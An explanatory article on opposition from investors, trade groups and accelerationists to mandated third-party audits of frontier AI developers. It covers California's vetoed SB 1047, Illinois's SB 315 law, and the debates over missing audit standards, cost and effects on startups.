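# Opposition to mandated AI audits from accelerationists, investors and tech trade groups

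## What audits did SB 1047 require, and who fought the bill?

In a third-party audit, an outside person or firm examines an AI developer and reports what it finds. Some developers have voluntarily invited outsiders in. Proposals to require audits in the United States have met steady opposition, chiefly from venture investors, technology trade groups and accelerationists, who believe that faster AI development is good and that rules slowing it do harm. The dispute developed over California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

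The bill reached very few companies. The version sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers of a "covered model", meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also applied to companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. A June staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the 10^26 threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence. Developers could not have avoided the bill by moving out of state, because it covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they had their headquarters, as Wiener (2024) pointed out in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements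 by Y Combinator & a16z*.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety framework, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol", for finding and limiting severe risks. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model committing serious crimes with little human supervision; or other harm of comparable gravity. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a senior officer had to sign a yearly statement of compliance.

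The state Attorney General would enforce the bill and could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused actual harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

### The audit clause

From 1 January 2026, SB 1047 would have required each developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the section of the bill that lists the duties above. This was a compliance audit rather than a safety evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves. The two overlapped somewhat, because the duties included taking "reasonable care" over safeguards and holding back any model that posed an "unreasonable risk". To certify compliance with those duties, an auditor would have needed some view of whether the developer's tests were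 good enough.

The developer had to give the auditor any unredacted materials the audit required, but the clause didn't specify whether "materials" included access to the model itself. The auditor then had to produce a report, signed by the lead auditor, that assessed in detail the steps the developer had taken to comply, listed any instances of noncompliance and made recommendations, and assessed internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority.

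The developer then had to publish the report, redacting only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General received the same redacted copy and could request the full one, which was exempt from California's public records law. The developer had to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The bill also forbade auditors to knowingly make a material misrepresentation, and they faced fines of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

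A bad audit report would not have automatically triggered any consequence, such as a ban on releasing or selling the model. The Attorney General could have used the report as evidence in a lawsuit, and the public could have read it.

SB 1047 gave California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2027 to issue binding auditing requirements, which it then had to renew every year. The agency had to consult academics, industry and open-source developers. The requirements had to be consistent with federal guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute, and needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, whose members could hold no financial stake in the regulated companies. The first audits would have been due up to a year before the agency's deadline for issuing the requirements. Until the requirements were issued, auditors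 had only to follow "best practices for auditors". The audit clause also mistakenly refers auditors to subdivision (d) of the agency's instructions, which covers computing thresholds, instead of subdivision (e), which covers the auditing rules.

### How the clause got into the bill

For its first four months SB 1047 had no audit mandate. Under the California Legislature's text of 16 April 2024, developers had to make sure they followed their own safety frameworks, by means that included audits, "including through third parties as appropriate". The text also included an optional scheme under which a state office could accredit outside certifiers for three years at a time.

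The mandate came from the Assembly's privacy committee, which heard the bill on 18 June. Its amendments kept the accreditation scheme and made using it compulsory. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to the transcript CalMatters published, and the amended bill appeared in print on 20 June.

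The California Legislature's version history shows that the bill was amended three more times, on 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. By the last amendment, the clause required the yearly audit found in the enrolled text, starting two years earlier, in 2026, and the certificate and accreditation scheme had been removed. An objection to "the audit requirement" in late June was therefore an objection to a private certifier with power to hold up a product, while the same objection in late August would have been to an annual report.

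The June committee amendments that added the audit mandate also removed the provision that trade groups had attacked hardest. Earlier drafts had let a developer avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing.

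### The opponents

The bill passed the Senate in May by 32 votes to 1, with little organised resistance. Most of the campaign against it dates from June, when it reached the Assembly.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, had invested in AI companies including Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. General partner Anjney Midha began the firm's public case against the bill on 19 June. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) said the bill would make developers legally liable for what other people did with their models. The firm then published an open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" (Fortune, 2024), followed by a longer letter on 2 August.

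Y Combinator is a startup incubator that takes shares in very young companies, and about half of those it was backing in mid-2024 were AI-related. Its head of public policy, Luther Lowe, said the founders who signed its letter spoke for "Little Tech", a term Andreessen Horowitz also uses to distinguish startups from the largest technology companies. The National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade body, joined the opposition late. In NVCA (2024), it asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of hundreds of venture firms and their portfolio companies.

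Chamber of Progress and NetChoice are trade groups funded by technology companies. Chamber of Progress calls itself center-left, and its corporate partners have included Amazon, Apple and Google. The group said in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that its partners have no vote on or veto over its positions. NetChoice leans towards free markets and often sues states over internet laws. Its members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

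Meta also fought the bill under its own name. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta told lawmakers that SB 1047 would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google made a similar argument in a letter. Meta had a particular stake because it gave away the weights of its Llama models. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, became the best-known researcher to campaign against the bill, mainly in defence of open research.

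The accelerationists' opposition was philosophical. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, set out much of their philosophy in two 2023 essays. *Why AI Will Save the World* called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, and argued that large companies, startups and open-source projects should all be free to build as fast as they can. The blunter *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* argued that if AI is slowed, people will die whom a better AI would have saved. It listed "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of a long campaign against progress. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is a looser online movement that began under pseudonyms in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos". Its followers regard technological growth as a natural process that markets steer better than regulators could.

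Accelerationists who see delay itself as the harm have little reason to want a better-designed audit. Trade groups, by contrast, usually name some other kind of rule that they would accept. The two camps still worked side by side against SB 1047 in 2024. Brian Chau, who ran a small Washington non-profit named Alliance for the Future, organised meetups for "AI Bloomers" (the reverse of doomers). He also campaigned against the bill in his newsletter, From the New World, describing it as an intentional attempt to destroy startups and open-source AI. Chamber of Progress' campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* listed his organisation among the bill's opponents, alongside a16z and the established trade associations.

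### Three letters

The earliest of the three main letters predates the audit mandate and does not use the word "audit". Chamber of Progress (2024) sent it to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, three months before the privacy committee added the mandate. The group's main complaint was that developers would need a certification before training, which it considered "effectively impossible" to obtain. It also argued that the bill would entrench incumbents by treating brand-new models more harshly than derivatives (copies or modified versions of existing models), and that lawmakers should target people who misuse AI instead of developers. It praised the plan for a public computing cluster.

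Y Combinator's letter came out on 21 June, one day after the amended bill appeared in print, so it narrowly postdates the mandate. Gardiner and Korte's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024), a Politico newsletter, reported that more than 140 AI startup founders had signed. Lowe said the letter had come together in less than 48 hours, which would put the drafting after the committee hearing. Founders working that fast may well have used an older version of the bill.

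Audits seem to have played no part on either side of the dispute. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* lists four concerns: liability for other people's misuse, a computing threshold that would soon look arbitrary, a "kill switch" that could amount to a ban on open-source AI, and vague wording. The founders also feared prison, because the bill then required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied to each claim on 1 July, writing that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that the shutdown duty covered only models still in the developer's control. The enrolled bill no longer included the perjury language, as the founders had wanted.

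The joint veto letter is the most telling of the three because its signatories had the late-August text, which required a yearly audit from 2026. NetChoice (2024) and Chamber of Progress signed it with two regional business groups (the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group), the startup advocacy group Engine, the think tanks R Street Institute and TechFreedom, and an organisation named Context Fund. Chamber of Progress released it on 28 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill. The signatories did not mention the audit. They argued that the state should regulate misuse and leave model development alone, that the harms in question were "entirely theoretical", and that the bill would bring "burdensome compliance costs". They did not itemise those costs, which would have included the audit.

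The signatories had evidently looked closely at the relevant part of the bill, since they complained specifically that the Government Operations Agency could redefine "covered model", exposing developers to "regulatory whim". They passed over the agency's instructions to write binding auditing rules, which come directly after that power. The complaint was also somewhat exaggerated. The agency could adjust the number of operations but could not lower the $100 million floor, and the bill let developers make their own reasonable estimate of training costs.

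### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His first objection, nearly the opposite of the startups' complaint, was that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, applying strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model while exempting a smaller one in a high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted regulation to rest on evidence, and said the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", a phrase quoted in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* by Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor who had opposed the bill.

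That last reason resembles the joint letter's charge that the harms were theoretical. Ng gave much of the credit for the veto to campaigners against the bill, including LeCun, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Garry Tan of Y Combinator. But Newsom did not adopt their whole case. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. His veto message does not mention third-party audits.

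## Can audits be required before there are standards and auditors?

Most of the 2024 letters against SB 1047 did not discuss its audit clause, but one objection from that summer later became the trade groups' main argument against audits. In a 2 August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained about "the lack of standardized metrics and benchmarks for assessing AI safety". The firm wrote that without them, audits would be difficult for both the auditors and the companies being audited. The argument took up two sentences in a part of the letter about civil liability, after a list of duties the firm considered too expensive for startups.

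SB 1047's timetable supported the firm's argument, since the first audits could have come up to a year before the state's auditing rules. In the meantime, auditors could have drawn some guidance from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. But that framework is voluntary, and it describes how to manage risk without setting an acceptable level of it, so two auditors could have used it and reached different verdicts on the same company.

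Legislators could have fixed the dates by moving the first audit back a year. The bill's ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk" was a harder problem. An auditor would have had to judge whether developers had obeyed the ban, and the missing metrics matter a good deal for that judgement.

Andreessen Horowitz also warned that competitors could use public records requests to get confidential material from the audits. That complaint doesn't apply to the bill Newsom vetoed, which exempted the full audit report from the public records law.

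### The Illinois law

The argument returned when other states considered requiring audits. In New York, the American Innovators Network campaigned against the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI safety. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) describes the network as a coalition of young AI startups and venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the legislature initially passed the act with an audit requirement, but the requirement was removed during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

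Illinois kept its audit requirement. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment replacing the entire text of Senate Bill 315, a 2025 bill. The Senate adopted it and three other amendments on 21 May and passed the bill the same day by 52 votes to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

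The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, places the audit duty on "large frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, protects unreleased model weights, and handles risks from using its own models internally.

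The audits start on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Every year the company must hire a third party to check its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

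The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if it fails to get an audit or to follow its own framework. The Act doesn't separately penalize a developer for receiving a critical report, although the failings described in the report could be violations.

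Legislators had already tightened these rules before the trade groups asked for a veto. The 11 May draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have started audits on 1 January 2027. It required auditors only to follow "best practices", much as SB 1047 had, and set no test of their competence. According to Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026), legislators changed the draft to address concerns from Senate Republicans, the AI developer Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill.

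### The case against the Illinois audits

NetChoice makes the missing-standards argument at greatest length in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), submitted on 26 May, the day before the House vote. The bill required audits to follow generally accepted standards, but NetChoice argued that no standards body, regulator or industry group had written any for frontier model safety, and that nobody licensed or certified auditors in the field. It said companies would therefore have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk a fine of up to $3 million.

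NetChoice accepted that qualified auditors might eventually emerge, but objected that the bill gave nobody the job of developing the standards and set no timetable for doing so. This objection is correct, and the Illinois law is weaker here than SB 1047, which told a state agency to write auditing rules. The Illinois Act also does not specify which "generally accepted auditing standards" it means.

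Other groups made narrower versions of the same case. In its *Letter to Senator Edly Allen on SB 315*, the Consumer Technology Association warned the bill's Senate sponsor that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on what standards they should follow. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", as Schweikert reported. Chamber of Progress wrote to lawmakers on the morning of the House vote. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, said the bill would expose sensitive systems to "untested auditors" under a regime that was "all liability and no standards", according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The article lists Andreessen Horowitz among the group's partners.

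The Act partly addresses Kovacevich's worry about sensitive systems. Auditors get access to "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but the developer can limit their note-taking, bind them to confidentiality and make them read the materials on its premises.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade body, asked Illinois to study auditing before requiring audits. In its 5 June veto request, CCIA (2026) said the state should find out whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would apply, how the state would keep their work consistent, and whether it needed a licensing scheme. It cited Connecticut and Virginia as models. Virginia has ordered a state department to study the feasibility of "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would assess AI systems against standards meant to prevent injury and property damage. The study covers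 whether objective metrics exist, whether the state could license such bodies, and what overseeing them would cost.

California had considered a similar scheme. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers who obtained it would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year.

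Virginia's study is a reasonable approach to that kind of certification, which depends on measuring how safe an AI system is. It fits the Illinois law less well, because an Illinois auditor examines whether a company has met its legal duties. Even if Virginia concluded that nobody can yet measure AI safety objectively, an Illinois auditor could still check whether a company had done what it promised. CCIA's questions about who is qualified to audit and how to keep audits consistent apply to both.

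### Checking promises and judging risk

The main reply to the trade groups is that a compliance audit does not require an agreed measure of safety. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights made this argument after the Illinois law was signed, calling the required audit "relatively modest" because it checks whether a developer follows its own published framework. The centre accepted that safety benchmarks remain contested, but argued that the law avoids this problem because it does not require auditors to assess a model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate.

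Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every finished model, before release, for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to have a senior risk officer review the results. To check whether the developer ran these tests, an auditor can list the year's releases and compare them with the test logs. The logs should show which version of each model the developer tested and when, and the developer should have a record of the officer's review. If the developer released four models but tested one of them only in an early version, the auditor reports a deviation and includes the developer's explanation. The auditor can do all this without knowing whether the test is a good predictor of real danger.

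Now suppose the auditor has to decide whether the remaining risk was reasonable. The same logs show that the model's safeguards blocked 98 percent of dangerous requests. The auditor would need to know how much the other 2 percent would help a real attacker, how likely an attack is, and how much extra danger the public should accept. In its testimony, NetChoice asked whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, or 0.01 percent. There is no agreed answer, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

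The lack of standards is a strong objection to audits that judge whether risk was reasonable, but a weak one to audits that check whether a company ran its tests. SB 1047 would have required both kinds, so Andreessen Horowitz had better grounds for raising the objection in 2024 than NetChoice had in 2026.

The Illinois audit still requires judgement, because auditors must decide what counts as substantial compliance and which deviations are material. The audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor could hardly check a developer's claim that its model is safe without forming some view of the danger. The Act excuses such statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith.

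A larger weakness is that the audit can only be as demanding as the framework. The Act lists the subjects a framework must address but sets almost no minimum for what the company must promise. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights noted that several developers' frameworks contain commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor cannot meaningfully check. A company that expects an audit has some incentive to make its promises vaguer, but the Act requires it to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

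Standards could also describe how thorough an audit is, without settling how much risk is acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company. A published level would help readers decide how far to rely on an auditor's conclusions. Illinois could have answered part of NetChoice's complaint by naming such a level, but its law leaves the depth of the audit to professional practice.

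### Terms from another bill

NetChoice also argued that nobody could audit compliance with undefined terms. In its testimony, it objected to "unreasonable catastrophic risk", "meaningful human oversight" and "severe emotional distress". It said the bill banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

The enacted duties contain no such ban, and of these terms they include only "meaningful human oversight". The other two are also missing from the corresponding parts of the Illinois General Assembly's text of 21 May, the version the Senate passed five days before NetChoice testified. Both appear in House Bill 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a separate proposal by Representative Daniel Didech, who also sponsored SB 315 in the House. That bill covers chatbots and child safety as well as catastrophic risk, and includes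 the deployment ban that NetChoice described. NetChoice seems to have reused criticism written for that bill.

A week later, NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) repeated the argument about missing auditors almost word for word. It left out the section on definitions and the group's earlier suggestion of an independent study, and asked Pritzker to veto the bill or strike the audit clause.

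The Act doesn't define "meaningful human oversight." Auditors don't have to certify that a company has such oversight, though NetChoice feared they would. The Act uses the phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The phrase therefore affects which dangers a framework must cover. Levi and colleagues note that California and New York limit catastrophic risk in the same way, so developers already have to interpret the idea there.

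### Who would do the audits?

Even an audit that only checks promises needs a competent auditor. Jeremy Kudon, director of the American Innovators Network, said that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models, according to The Center Square's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern*. But Illinois requires demonstrated competence rather than accreditation, so the lack of accredited auditors does not by itself make compliance impossible. It does make it harder for a company to know in advance whether the state will accept its chosen auditor.

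Supporters named two sources of auditors. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, told WIRED that developers could use the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) or members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of small research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Accounting firms are used to checking records and controls, while the research organisations know how to test frontier models. The Act allows an auditor to contract for technical expertise, so the two could work together. Didech told Schweikert that an AI working group of lawmakers had looked into the supply of auditors and that he was comfortable keeping the requirement, though this is weaker evidence than a list of firms ready to do the work would be.

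The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights went further and argued that the law itself would help the auditing profession develop, because companies that must buy audits give others a reason to develop methods and train staff. The profession has almost 18 months between the law's signing and the date audits become mandatory. It may have longer in practice, because the duty to follow a framework begins on the same day, so the first auditors will have little conduct to examine at the start of 2028. Levi and colleagues, lawyers at Skadden, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. If developers do, auditors will have paid work before the deadline.

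Lawmakers have required audits in other difficult areas. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, compares the Illinois requirement with audit requirements in the European Union's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's law on age-appropriate design. These precedents make an audit mandate less unusual, but they concern online content and don't show whether enough people understand frontier AI safety.

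Better evidence on that came in autumn 2026, when leading developers voluntarily gave outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

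These arrangements show that developers can find outsiders they trust with sensitive information, and agree terms with them, without a licensing system. They still fall short of the audits Illinois requires, because a company that invites an assessor can negotiate what the assessor examines, whereas an Illinois auditor must cover every duty in the relevant section of the Act. METR's involvement with both companies also suggests that there are few experienced assessors.

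A larger test is due at the end of the year. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Google and Meta are members of NetChoice, which told Illinois in May that audits beginning in 2028 were impossible. NetChoice says its views are not necessarily those of its members, and the White House commitments are voluntary, so the companies do not face the fines NetChoice warned about. Even so, they have agreed to find auditors a year before Illinois requires them to. The timetable also resembles SB 1047's, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

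## What would audits cost, and would they favour the largest companies?

Opponents of mandated audits often argue that audits would hurt small companies more than large ones, because part of an audit's cost is fixed. Whatever the company's size, an auditor has to read its safety framework, interview the people responsible for it and write a report. A company with ten thousand employees can usually spread that cost over far more revenue than a company with ten. A mandate would therefore protect established companies from startups, and established companies might support it for that reason.

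In its August 2024 letter on SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz listed the audit among duties that might look simple to a large company but would be "substantial and burdensome requirements from a startup's perspective". The firm used similar reasoning about the sworn risk certificates the bill then required, writing that the market would become more concentrated because large software companies have "armies of lawyers" while startups have to hire expensive outside counsel.

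Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, said in the recorded conversation *What Counts as an AI Startup?* that some AI startups consist of seven people, most with computer science PhDs and none with a background in law. He said working with an outside auditor would slow such a team "massively", while Meta or Google could hire more lawyers. His point is as much about time as money. If one person in a company of seven spends three months on an audit, the company loses a seventh of its workforce for that time.

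The claim that large companies want regulation comes from Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "baptists and bootleggers". Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought alcohol was immoral, and bootleggers gained from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. In *The Precautionary Empire*, an essay for Andreessen Horowitz, McCune (2025) applied the idea to advocacy groups. He wrote that many take money from "legacy corporations that benefit from stifling competition", but he named no groups or corporations.

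McCune also called SB 1047's audits "virtually impossible-to-achieve", but did not explain why. The description fits the June 2024 draft, which made certificates compulsory, better than the bill Newsom vetoed. Under the vetoed bill, a company could have met the audit requirement even if the auditor's report was critical.

### What an audit might cost

Andreessen Horowitz's letter, McCune's essay and the firm's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* give no price for an audit. The guide says only that audits, impact assessments and disclosures "cost money and capacity".

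The firm has since acknowledged that good evidence is scarce. Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer who signed the 2024 letter, and Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, wrote in *The Evidence Gap* (2026) that judges weighing the burdens of state AI laws against their benefits rarely have systematic data on either. They said companies are often the best source of data on compliance costs, and proposed that the federal government let companies report those costs anonymously. Andreessen Horowitz could collect some of this data itself, since it said in its 2024 letter that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms.

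The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules for general-purpose AI models then under discussion in the European Union. For models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations, it put that cost at between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model. An audit would account for only part of that cost. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, so it had a reason to want a low figure, though it described its assumptions as very conservative.

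*How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a second estimate, which California officials made of the cost of requiring businesses to assess privacy risks. The officials used a blended wage of $56.40 an hour for clerical staff, compliance officers and lawyers, and multiplied the cost per business by the number of businesses affected to get a total of $89 million to $354 million in the first year. They expected later assessments to cost 15 to 30 percent as much. The same method could produce an estimate for AI audits, though specialists in frontier AI safety would charge far more than $56.40 an hour. The total would depend heavily on how many companies the law covered, and the first audit would probably cost the most.

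Researchers who take audits seriously also accept that they cost money. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists additional cost, information security risks and reputational risks among the drawbacks of having outsiders check whether a company follows its safety framework.

If a yearly audit cost $1 million, a figure invented for illustration that includes the company's own staff time, it would equal 1 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, the minimum for a covered model under SB 1047. It would be 0.2 percent of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which the Illinois law applies, and 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. The smallest covered company would therefore pay 100 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest, which supports the fixed-cost argument,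 but the share would still be small.

A $10 million audit would be a noticeable expense, equal to 10 percent of a $100 million training budget and 2 percent of $500 million in revenue. Even a $1 million audit would have been a serious expense for a company that SB 1047 covered only because it had spent just over $10 million fine-tuning someone else's model.

### Would auditors have a monopoly?

Fees also depend on how many auditors compete for the work. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a letter from a coalition of business groups, warned that mandatory audits "would effectively grant a monopoly today". The coalition said very few companies, and potentially only one, could do the work. It argued that if the law suddenly forced businesses to hire auditors, the existing ones could charge "inflated fees without competition", and consumers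 would pay higher prices. The coalition didn't estimate the fees.

AB 1018 covered automated systems that make or assist important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, rather than frontier models. The April 2025 draft applied to businesses of every size and required an outside audit from any business whose automated decisions affected at least 6,000 people in three years. Many businesses would have been looking for an auditor at once, so the coalition had good reason to expect high fees at first.

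A law on frontier developers creates far fewer customers, and most of them are large enough to bargain over fees. But experienced auditors are also scarce, so fees could still be high in the first years. When a company first passes the Illinois revenue threshold, its larger rivals might already have hired the best-known auditors.

However, high fees should attract new auditors unless something keeps them out. The coalition seemed to expect this, because it also warned of "a costly cottage industry tomorrow". Illinois does not license auditors, which makes it easier for new ones to enter the market. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the state to study a licensing scheme, which could improve audit quality but would also limit the number of auditors and so tend to raise fees.

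### Would startups have to pay?

The cost argument is about startups, so it matters whether the laws would have covered any. Wiener told Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator on 1 July 2024 that SB 1047 applied to "only large labs, not startups", because a covered model had to cost more than $100 million to train. He said he had added that minimum to avoid covering startups by accident.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage startups routinely spent more than that on training. As evidence, the firm said many AI startups, including several of its own, had "received well over $100 million from investors" to fund training. But the bill counted the cost of training one model, rather than the total a company had raised. A startup that raised $150 million and trained three models for $30 million each would have fallen well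 below the threshold. The firm did not name any startup that had spent $100 million on a single model.

The firm had a better argument when it predicted that the bill would soon cover many startups. It cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, developers would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 20 months, even though it was roughly ten times beyond any existing model. But the firm weakened its case by using the wrong threshold when it counted three existing models, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, above 3 × 10^25 operations. The bill set that threshold for fine-tuning an existing covered model, and the firm compared it with the computing power used to train these three from scratch.

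Appenzeller later called any number written into law "a time bomb". He said that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about four quadrillion operations per second, roughly a thousand times as many as chips could ten years earlier. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. If chips improved by another factor of a thousand in the next decade, one chip could do it in less than ten months, and a hobbyist could train a model above the limit.

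That is a good objection to a law that counts only operations. But SB 1047 covered a model only if it also cost more than $100 million, adjusted for inflation, and faster chips make the same amount of computing cheaper. The law would not have covered the hobbyist, though it might have covered a well-funded startup. Appenzeller said a couple of PhD students can now sometimes raise more than $100 million. If they spent it all on one model, they could probably afford an audit but might struggle to find the time.

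Andreessen Horowitz prefers thresholds based on revenue, because a company with high revenue has a successful product and can probably pay for lawyers. The Illinois law has such a threshold, so it largely avoids the problem the firm described in 2024. NetChoice nevertheless told Illinois legislators that compliance burdens disproportionately harm startups and smaller companies, and asked them to at least remove the audit provisions.

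Appenzeller and Perault noted one exception, a small company that reached a "run rate" of $500 million a year after about 15 months. A run rate projects annual revenue from a shorter period, but the Illinois law uses actual revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company would have some time to prepare. The law would also apply only if the company had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

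Other opponents have objected to exempting small companies at all. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September staff analysis of the narrower bill Wiener wrote after the veto, quotes a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. The groups wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small developers can build powerful models. The expert group Newsom convened after the veto had similarly warned about thresholds based on company size.

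These trade groups have a point. Exempting small companies addresses the complaint about cost but leaves some potentially dangerous models unaudited. Legislators can't fully satisfy both objections, but they could reduce the conflict by requiring simpler audits of smaller developers.

### Which companies supported audits?

Most of the largest developers did not support mandated audits in 2024, which is evidence against the claim that audits would protect them. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. Anthropic was more favourable, telling Newsom after the August amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill had drawn opposition and concern from "nearly every major developer and investor", which is hard to reconcile with the firm's claim in the same letter that the bill would help big technology companies at the expense of startups.

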